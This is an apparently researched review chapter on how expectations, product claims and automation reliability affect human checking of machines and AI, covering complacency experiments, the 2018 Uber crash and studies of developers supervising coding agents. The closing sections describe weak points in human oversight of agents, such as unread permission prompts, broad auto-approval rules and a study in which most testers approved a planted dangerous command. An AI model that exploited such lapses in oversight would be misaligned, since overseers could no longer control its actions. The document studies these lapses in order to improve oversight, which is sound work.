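In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied people's expectations in longer work with a chatbot. Each of 162 participants used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 or one of three versions of Claude. Before starting, they saw a page introducing a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the models' positions on public leaderboards.

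A third of the participants saw a page describing the model they would use, another third read about a better model, and the rest read about a worse one. For example, someone might read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5. The descriptions changed what people expected.

| Description | Expected usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Expected intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated the model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
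| Matched the model | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated the model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap in expected intelligence came mostly from the low ratings of people who had read about a worse model. Overstating the model's abilities raised expectations only slightly above those of people who read an accurate description, perhaps because most people already expect a lot from a chatbot. The sham-AI experiments described earlier are consistent with this.

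Participants then spent at least five minutes with the model on each of three tasks: trying to reproduce a picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and making up funny phrases from sets of initials. When they rated the model again afterward, those who had read an exaggerated description lowered their ratings, and those who had read an unflattering one raised theirs. The gap narrowed but did not close, even though people with an exaggerated description had, on average, used weaker models. People familiar with chatbots were affected as much as others.

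GPT-5 scored the quality of the work. Better models led to better scores, while the description had no clear effect. The scores are imprecise, since they agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who also agreed only weakly with one another.

The quality of participants' results did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Opinions improved when people felt the model had met their expectations and when they became more confident about working with it. However, imprecise scores could hide a link between quality and changes in opinion, and asking whether a model met expectations is close to asking whether one's opinion of it went up or down.

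Morabito and colleagues also report that the descriptions changed how people worked. In the task with the initials, people who read an exaggerated description sent more and shorter messages, mostly commands such as "try again". Those who read an unflattering one wrote longer messages and built on the model's suggestions. The phrases submitted by the group that read the exaggerated description were about twice as close to the model's own wording.

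These differences may not come from the descriptions alone. The researchers could not overstate the best model or understate the worst, so two thirds of the people with an exaggerated description used one of the weakest models and none used one of the strongest. The reverse was true for people with an unflattering description. Someone with a weak model may type "try again" simply because its jokes are bad. The researchers adjusted for the actual model when they analyzed changes in opinion, but not in their main comparison of working styles, which is between the whole groups.

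The study did not test whether people with high expectations miss more errors, because none of the tasks contained a hidden mistake and nobody recorded whether participants checked anything. Submitting the model's wording with few changes might indicate less scrutiny, but a joke does not have to be accurate. The finding that descriptions did not affect quality therefore does not extend to work where quality depends on catching the system's errors.

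Participants could also see how good their pictures and jokes were, which brought their opinions closer to the truth. Silent errors would have given them much less to learn from, so a false first impression might last longer. However, the study covered a single session, and the remaining gap might disappear after weeks of use.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards partly measure expectations. Their experiment supports this when people know the name of the model they are rating. Chatbot Arena hides models' names until people have voted, which should remove much of the effect, though some voters may recognize a model by its style.

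### Leaderboards that researchers distrust

People who know the weaknesses of benchmarks may use them anyway. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers (six graduate students and two postdocs) about how they choose language models. The interviewees distrusted leaderboard rankings but used them as a rough guide. They preferred rankings based on people's votes to scores on fixed tests.

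There are good reasons to distrust model rankings. Sadeghi and colleagues cite work showing that removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which model comes first, and that reordering the answers in a multiple-choice test can shift the rankings substantially. A ranking is still a reasonable rough guide, because a model near the top is probably better than one near the bottom even if the exact order means little.

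Sadeghi and colleagues call this combination of distrust and use nearly universal among the people they interviewed, but five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and one estimated that 90 percent of their use was based on recommendations. Benchmark scores may still influence such users indirectly, if the people who recommend a model have seen them, but the users then hear that the model is good without hearing what it was tested on.

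The interviews are about choosing a model and provide no evidence on how closely anyone checks its work afterward. A leaderboard that is adequate for that choice could still be useless for deciding how much to check, because it shows which model makes fewer errors on a test, not how many errors the model makes in the user's own work.

### Accuracy claims in advertising

Companies that sell AI tools sometimes promise a specific level of accuracy, and in a few cases someone has tested the claim. The best-known example is legal research. After the scandals over invented court citations, legal publishers offered tools that look up real documents before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

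In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put about 200 legal questions to AI legal research tools. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17 percent of their answers, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in about 33 percent. GPT-4, a general chatbot with no legal database, did so in 43 percent.

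The advertisement and the measurement do not quite contradict each other, because a tool that invents no citations can still mislead a lawyer by linking to a real case that does not support the claim. A lawyer who has read about the scandals may check that each case exists but not whether it supports the claim. That check catches invented citations, which these tools had largely eliminated, but misses the errors that remained.

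The measured error rates do not represent everyday legal research, because the researchers included questions with a false premise, which are harder than most, and the publishers have changed their tools since 2024. The study also did not examine whether lawyers believed the advertising or checked less because of it.

An accuracy figure can fail to hold outside the test that produced it, as the Workado case shows. The company advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found it only 53 percent accurate on general text, barely better than chance. According to the commission, Workado claimed the tool was developed on a wide range of writing, but the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic text. The settlement bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

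Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a rate of severe hallucinations below 1 in 100,000. In 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement after an investigation found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. The settlement requires it to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them.

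Very low error rates are difficult to establish. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, a company would need about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error (3 divided by the error rate). Reviewers would have to check every summary carefully enough to catch such an error. No hospital could confirm the rate from its own experience in a reasonable time. The rate also depends on what counts as severe, which the company decides.

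In both cases, the authorities objected to the claims themselves and did not have to show that customers had become careless. A hospital that believed the advertised figure would have had good reason to stop checking summaries, but there is no public evidence on whether any did.

### The name "Autopilot"

A product's name can also suggest a level of reliability without stating a number. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Eric Teoh asked more than 2,000 drivers what they thought would be safe to do while using such systems. He gave them the systems' names but not the makers or any description.

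Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot. No more than about a third thought so for any of the other four names, which included ProPILOT Assist and Super Cruise. Six percent thought it would be safe to take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others. These beliefs did not match what the systems allowed, since Cadillac's Super Cruise was designed for hands-free driving and Autopilot was not.

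The word may explain only part of this. Autopilot was by far the most famous of the five systems, and people who recognized it may have been thinking of news reports or videos of drivers with their hands off the wheel. Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness avoided this problem in a 2020 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety by inventing the names. They introduced 90 people to the same Cadillac system, calling it "AutonoDrive" for some and "DriveAssist" for others. The "AutonoDrive" introduction emphasized what the system could do, while the "DriveAssist" introduction emphasized its limits. Of those who heard "AutonoDrive", 42 percent thought the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 11 percent for "DriveAssist". The "AutonoDrive" group was also more willing to do other things while using the system, such as talking on the phone.

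This shows that a name and description together can change beliefs and intentions when the car stays the same. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the name, or that people would pay less attention on the road.

Experience with a system may shape drivers' expectations more than its name does. In a 2022 IIHS survey of regular users, 53 percent of those with Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise ranked highest even though its name suggests less automation than "Autopilot" does. Drivers who can routinely take their hands off the wheel may conclude that the car needs little help. People who want a car that drives itself may also be more likely to buy one of these systems.

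In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for systems that only assist the driver (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge said the names were part of an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026).

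The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to stop using the name "Autopilot". In February 2026, the DMV decided that Tesla had done enough to avoid suspension. Tesla no longer uses the name in its California marketing and now adds "supervised" to Full Self-Driving, according to the Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026).

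Tesla had more success against its customers. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a group over the company's self-driving claims. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. It did not rule on the name "Autopilot". The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

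Researchers who study drivers on the road face a similar difficulty. A Tesla owner's beliefs may come from the name, the website, the news, a friend or thousands of miles of uneventful driving. To measure the effect of the name, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the car and the driver's experience the same, and record where the driver looks.

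## How monitoring changes as automation becomes more reliable

In a laboratory, researchers can set how often automation fails and count how many failures people catch. Many of these experiments use a simulated cockpit, where participants do some tasks by hand while a program monitors the instruments. Psychologists use the term "complacency" for reduced monitoring of automation that has usually worked.

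### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In the main experiment, 24 adults kept a target centered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while an automated routine monitored four gauges. There were 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period. When the routine detected one, a red light came on and the routine fixed it. When the routine missed one, participants had to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

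For some participants, the routine caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5 percent) or 9 of 16 (56.25 percent). For the others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Its average reliability was about 72 percent under both arrangements, but participants caught 82 percent of the malfunctions it missed when its reliability varied and 33 percent when its reliability was constant.

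The average error rate therefore cannot explain the difference. In an earlier report of the experiment, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) also found no significant difference between people whose automation was constantly 87.5 percent reliable and people whose automation was constantly 56.25 percent reliable, although these groups were very small. The researchers had predicted that constancy would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view if the device goes on behaving the same way. Automation whose reliability changes every ten minutes keeps upsetting that view. It also gives people a good reason to keep checking, because what they learned ten minutes ago may no longer be true.

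The failures were also silent, because a malfunction corrected itself without an alarm if nobody responded within ten seconds. In the group with 56.25 percent reliability, the routine missed seven malfunctions in every block, but someone who caught a third of them would have known of only two or three. As in the loop described earlier, people who looked less often saw fewer failures, which gave them less reason to look.

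The routine failed completely for the last 20 minutes. People used to constant reliability then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group. Hobbs and Li (2023) write in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that any mistake by automation quickly erodes people's trust. These participants, however, overlooked most of the mistakes.

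Complacency appeared only when people had other tasks to do. In a second experiment, participants who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability was constant. The instructions in the first experiment may have contributed to the complacency, because the researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, though they also warned that the routine was not completely reliable.

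### Rarer failures

Even the better of these routines failed every five minutes, far more often than automation in a real aircraft. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Most people noticed the failure if they were watching the gauges without automation or had no other task. When automation monitored the gauges and people had other tasks, only about half noticed it. Fewer people noticed a failure late in the session than one near the start.

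*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) describes two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Part of the research tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as reliability rose, and realistic levels of reliability impaired it severely. It also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and was worst on displays that took more thought to interpret.

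Singh, Tiwari and Singh trained 120 non-pilots on a flight simulator and also found more complacency when the automation's reliability was constant and high. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that both novices and experts become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it.

One larger experiment did not fit the pattern. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent, and caught about the same share of failures on each. They may have divided their attention without working out which display needed more of it, whereas someone monitoring a single system can adjust to its behavior. The kind of failure mattered more than the reliability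 of the display. Participants overlooked about two and a half times as many of the automation's misses as of its false alarms, probably because a false alarm draws attention to itself.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also led the experiment with business consultants described earlier, tested whether better AI makes professionals less careful. He paid 181 recruiters their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

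He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with AI recommendations that were right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy, and recruiters could try the AI on eight applications with feedback before the 32 that counted. The table uses his regression estimates, which leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

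| AI's accuracy | Decisions that followed the AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 8.1 | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 8.7 | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 100% | 85% | 19 | 8.1 | 85% |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the worse AI made people work harder, and the paper's title is misleading in suggesting that the better one put them to sleep. The differences in how often recruiters clicked to open sections of the application could be due to chance.

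The difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect AIs could also easily be due to chance (P = 0.52). Dell'Acqua bases his conclusion that worse AI led to better decisions mainly on a second measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. On that scale, the group with the 75 percent AI scored about 0.2 points higher (P = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the worse AI.

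Because each decision either followed the AI or overruled it, the table's figures also imply how many of the AI's errors the recruiters overruled. They overruled about half of the 85 percent AI's errors and about 95 percent of the 75 percent AI's. Recruiters would then have accepted an AI error in about 7 percent of decisions with the better AI and about 1 percent with the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI lost most of this advantage by rejecting 31 percent of its correct recommendations, against 22 percent for the better AI. These figures are rough, and 95 percent looks too high for people who were right only 72 percent of the time on their own. If they are approximately right, though, the better AI did make recruiters miss more of its errors, and the overall accuracy scores don't show this.

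In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins objects that the 85 percent AI would have done better without a recruiter. By that standard, recruiters relied too little on both that AI and the perfect one, whose advice they rejected 15 percent of the time even though the instructions said it was right in more than 99 percent of cases. Collins also notes that the descriptions differed in wording as well as percentage. The better AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Either the number or the words could have changed how much time recruiters spent.

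Whichever it was, the recruiters could have spent less time with the better AI without holding a false belief about it, since they knew its accuracy and had tested it. In Dell'Acqua's own theory, as in the checking model earlier in this reference, people put in less effort because they correctly expect their effort to achieve less. In his theory, final decisions are worst at intermediate levels of AI accuracy, where people often delegate to an AI that still makes mistakes.

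### Warnings that miss fewer hazards

People may also use better automation to take more risk. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) studied this with a standard laboratory game. Players earn a little money each time a balloon inflates, but lose that balloon's earnings if it bursts before they stop. In one experiment, 51 students played 90 rounds with a warning system. Before each round, an on-screen message told them that the system would give a warning 20, 50 or 80 percent of the time.

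Participants let the computer inflate the balloons that did not burst an average of 32.5 times with the least reliable system, 34.6 times with the middle one and 37.4 times with the most reliable. The number of burst balloons did not change significantly. In Evans's terms, f was roughly −1 for bursts, because people used the extra protection to earn more.

This was sensible. The warning came when the balloon was about half full, so a warning at the 25th pump meant it would burst somewhere between the 45th and the 56th. A player who knew this could safely go on for a while. Even without a warning, stopping at the 40th pump would have earned the most on average, given where the balloons were set to burst, so players at all three levels were still rather cautious.

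The experiment cannot show how much of the change came from what players believed, because the stated reliability and the real number of warnings rose together. Comparing only the rounds without a warning would help, since players in those rounds got the same protection and differed only in what they expected. Chen and Zhang attribute about a fifth of the effect of reliability to how much players felt in control of the inflation. But players rated their control after each balloon, so the rating may reflect how the round had gone.

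Automation did not always make people take more risks. In another of the experiments, with 55 students, players stopped earlier when the computer inflated the balloon (after 14.8 pumps on average) than when they inflated it themselves by pressing a key (17.0).

### Missing errors without believing anything false

People can miss errors even if they know exactly how often a system fails, partly because attention fades over time. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double jump, a task meant to resemble watching a radar screen. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. The task involved no automation, so trust in automation couldn't have caused the decline. The drop in detection between early and late failures in Molloy and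 Parasuraman's experiment may be the same effect.

Some of this fading may come from changing expectations. In 1964, Peter Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley found that people's performance fell more steeply if they had practiced with frequent signals and then faced rare ones. Part of the decline apparently came from people learning that there was less to find.

Rare targets are also easy to miss. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30 percent. They knew tools were rare and gave up each search sooner, which may have been reasonable.

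Not all of these misses came from failing to look. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that most of them disappeared when people could take back their last answer, which suggests that people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it too quickly. Later experiments with more realistic images still found many misses.

Workload also affects monitoring. In the cockpit experiments, people who caught nearly every failure when they had one task could miss most failures when they had three, and participants in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues also caught fewer when they were busier. Time pressure and weak incentives can reduce checking even by someone whose beliefs are accurate, as the checking model predicts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes in its framework for human oversight the time, resources and clear responsibilities an organization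 provides, as well as the skills and motivation of the person overseeing the AI.

### Telling the causes apart

To find out why people missed errors, researchers have to change one possible cause and hold the others constant, because the number of missed errors does not show the reason.

| Possible cause | A change that should help if this is the cause |
|---|---|
| Overtrust | Telling people the true error rate, while the system and the workload stay the same |
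| Fading attention | A rest or a change of task, with the same information about reliability |
| Rare failures | Adding more failures, even for people who already know how often the system fails |
| Workload | Taking away the other tasks |
| Time pressure or weak incentives | Allowing more time, or paying more for each error caught |

The third test is less clean than the others, because people who see more failures may also trust the system less.

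Researchers also need a standard for how much monitoring is enough. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, since even someone who divides their attention perfectly among several instruments will sometimes be looking at a different one when a failure occurs. They proposed comparing how often people look at an instrument with how often they should. By that test, some of the people in the cockpit experiments may have been busy rather than complacent.

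There is some evidence that overtrust makes people monitor automation less well. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind the research with Scerbo, measured trust and monitoring separately and found that trust rose and monitoring fell as the system became more reliable. People who trusted the automation more also monitored it less well overall. But monitoring less may also increase trust, since people who monitor less see fewer failures.

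A stronger test is to change what people believe about the automation while keeping the automation the same. In 2016, Laura Barg-Walkow and Wendy Rogers gave people automation that was right 75 percent of the time, but told some of them it was right 60 percent of the time, others 75 percent and others 90 percent. At first, people believed what they were told. After the first day, those told 90 percent had lowered their estimates to about the true figure, but those told 60 percent kept underestimating the automation for the rest of the experiment. Even so, the groups hardly differed in how they used it.

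That is evidence against a simple link between how reliable people believe automation is and how careful they are. Rechkemmer and Yin similarly found that a model's confidence scores changed people's beliefs much more than their behavior. However, if the automation rarely failed, people could believe a false claim about its reliability for much longer, and the claim could matter more.

Telling people when automation is likely to fail seems to affect their monitoring more than giving them an overall reliability percentage. In 2004, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson used the same kind of cockpit simulation as Parasuraman and colleagues, and found that people caught more of the failures when they had been told what circumstances affected the automation's reliability. With this information, people know when to check the automation, so their performance on other tasks need not suffer.

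These studies suggest that belief is one cause of reduced monitoring but rarely the only one. Belief alone does not easily explain why participants with a single task caught nearly every failure, because they could see how reliable the automation was just as well as participants with three tasks could.

### The fatal Uber crash of 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path. The operator had been looking down until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator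 would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to slow down.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. The Board described long periods of looking away as a typical effect of automation complacency, and listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against complacency as a contributing factor.

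Of the causes discussed above, a monotonous task with rare emergencies fits the record better than fading attention or heavy workload. The operator had driven the same route in self-driving mode 73 times. Fading attention does not explain her behavior well by itself, since she had looked at the phone throughout the trip, not just toward the end. Heavy workload is not a good explanation either, because watching a show was not part of the job.

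The Uber crash also shows weak supervision. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, so an operator who used a phone was unlikely to be caught. Some months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second employee in each car, which removed the one person who would have noticed at once. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, which made the operator's attention more important.

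The operator may have overtrusted the car, but the available evidence does not establish that she did. Nobody measured how reliable she thought the car was, and she told investigators that she had not been using her phones before the crash, so her account does not explain why she looked away. She had made dozens of trips on the same route without a serious accident, which could have convinced her that the car could handle the drive. But *The New York Times* reported shortly after the crash that Uber had been struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between operator interventions in Arizona. An operator who had to step in that often would have known that the car made mistakes, but could still have come to expect that none would be serious.

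## How closely people oversee AI agents in practice

A person who hands work to an AI agent becomes its supervisor, like the operator in Uber's test car. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little guidance, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software developers, who were the first to use them heavily. A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent then reads files, edits code and runs commands until the job seems to be done.

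The developer can review the plan before the agent starts work, approve or refuse individual actions when the agent asks for permission, interrupt it while it works, and check the finished code. These methods catch different problems. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code it produces.

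Developers seem to put most of their effort into the beginning and end of an agent's task. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results, but rarely watched it work. They usually gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers working with agents on their own projects, then studied Reddit discussions, where they also found developers concentrating their effort on planning.

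Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labor in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Claude Code took about ten actions per instruction on average.

### Approving more and interrupting more

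Early in 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval to let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

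The gradual rise in auto-approval is consistent with growing trust. Anthropic suggests that people were still careful but oversaw the agent differently, letting it work and stepping in when something went wrong. Another possible explanation is that they became less careful.

The rise in interruptions is weaker support for Anthropic's view than it seems. Someone who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, while someone who uses auto-approval has to interrupt it. People who switch to auto-approval may therefore interrupt more often even if they pay less attention overall.

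Interruptions also can't fully replace permission prompts. A user who is watching can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes files may finish before anyone reacts. Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed in August and September 2026, 65 percent said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34 percent when it was about to run a risky command, though this may just be because risky commands are rarer.

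Counting interruptions per turn can also be misleading if experienced users' turns are longer. In a study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that each instruction led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If turns also grew from 5 to 12 actions as people gained experience with Claude Code, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This is only an illustration, because an expert at a task may be new to the tool.

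The most experienced users were probably unusual too. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer new users toward approving each action.

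If people did become less careful, they may have had good reason. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users who judged the agent's reliability accurately would also step in less as it improved, but these figures are not enough to determine whether the staff relaxed by the right amount.

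People's trust in agents may have lagged behind the agents' reliability. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models could already have worked for longer than people let them, but people may also have been giving the agent bigger tasks.

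### Permission prompts and plans

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of plans. Anthropic thought the high approval rate meant many people were approving prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone cannot show how carefully people review an agent's requests. If 97 percent of the requests were acceptable, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 percent of them. People may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, but few care which command an agent uses to list the files in a folder.

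Users' settings are better evidence that many don't want to review individual actions. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without permission, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. The 97 percent figure therefore covers only the prompts that people had not turned off.

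The contrast between prompts and plans suggests that people check where they expect checking to be worthwhile. A plan is usually easier to judge than a command, and a mistake in it can waste hours of work, while a single prompt is probably harmless. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, which costs about 17 cents at the earlier rate of $1 a minute, and always reveals a dangerous command. If 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, reading the prompts is worthwhile only when a dangerous command would cost more than about $1,700. A developer working on a copy of a project with good backups could therefore sensibly approve prompts without reading them, but not one whose agent can reach a company's customer database.

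### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people notice dangerous permission prompts. The 1,053 participants, all paid professional testers, worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm because it never ran. Participants knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

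Only 143 participants, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

This fall suggests habit or fatigue, as well as the fading attention described earlier, because people have little time in a single session to change their opinion of an agent. A change of opinion could still have contributed, since someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands has some reason to expect the next to be harmless too. Each participant also saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

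Fatigue explains only a small part of the misses. Even early in a session, about 83 percent of participants approved the dangerous command. If participants had kept catching 17 percent throughout the session, they would have caught about 36 more of the 1,053 commands.

Anthropic had an interest in a low figure, because it was arguing for replacing most permission prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The participants were also not working on their own projects, so an error had almost no consequences for them. According to the checking model, even a person with an accurate view of the danger might not bother to read the prompts in that situation. Developers with their own files at risk would probably do better, but the test did not measure how much better. However, participants may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were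 being evaluated.

### Developers who distrust the code they accept

Many developers say they do not fully trust AI-written code but do not always check it. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 State of Code Developer Survey. Of these, 96 percent said they did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48 percent said they always verified it before committing it to the project's history.

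These answers conflict less than they seem to. A developer who thinks AI code is right 99 percent of the time and checks it nine times out of ten could still say that they don't fully trust it and don't always verify it. Effort also matters, since 38 percent said that AI code took more work to review than their colleagues' code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

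Many of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used shortcuts to judge an agent's work, taking a good plan as a sign that the work was good and passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, described earlier, participants missed most of the silent flaws in code that had passed its basic checks.

The interviews also suggest that people check more closely when the stakes are higher. One developer was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a prototype, while another, who worked on software that other people depended on, read and approved every line. But people tended to trust the agent when they knew too little to judge its work. One person had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code.

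Many developers who check an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, and 61 percent of them often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures are high partly because they count anyone who often did this for at least one of seven types of action. For any single type, the share ranged from 21 percent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36 percent, for using the internet or other outside services.

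### How much perceived reliability explains

Wu and colleagues found that developers who had heard about failures tended to check agents' actions less, which suggests that beliefs about reliability are not the main influence on checking. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions less carefully than others did for six of the seven types of action, although they had more to lose from a mistake.

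Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. People who approve actions freely may run into more incidents, or people who choose higher answers on one survey question may tend to do so on others. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and it relies on developers' own accounts of what they do.
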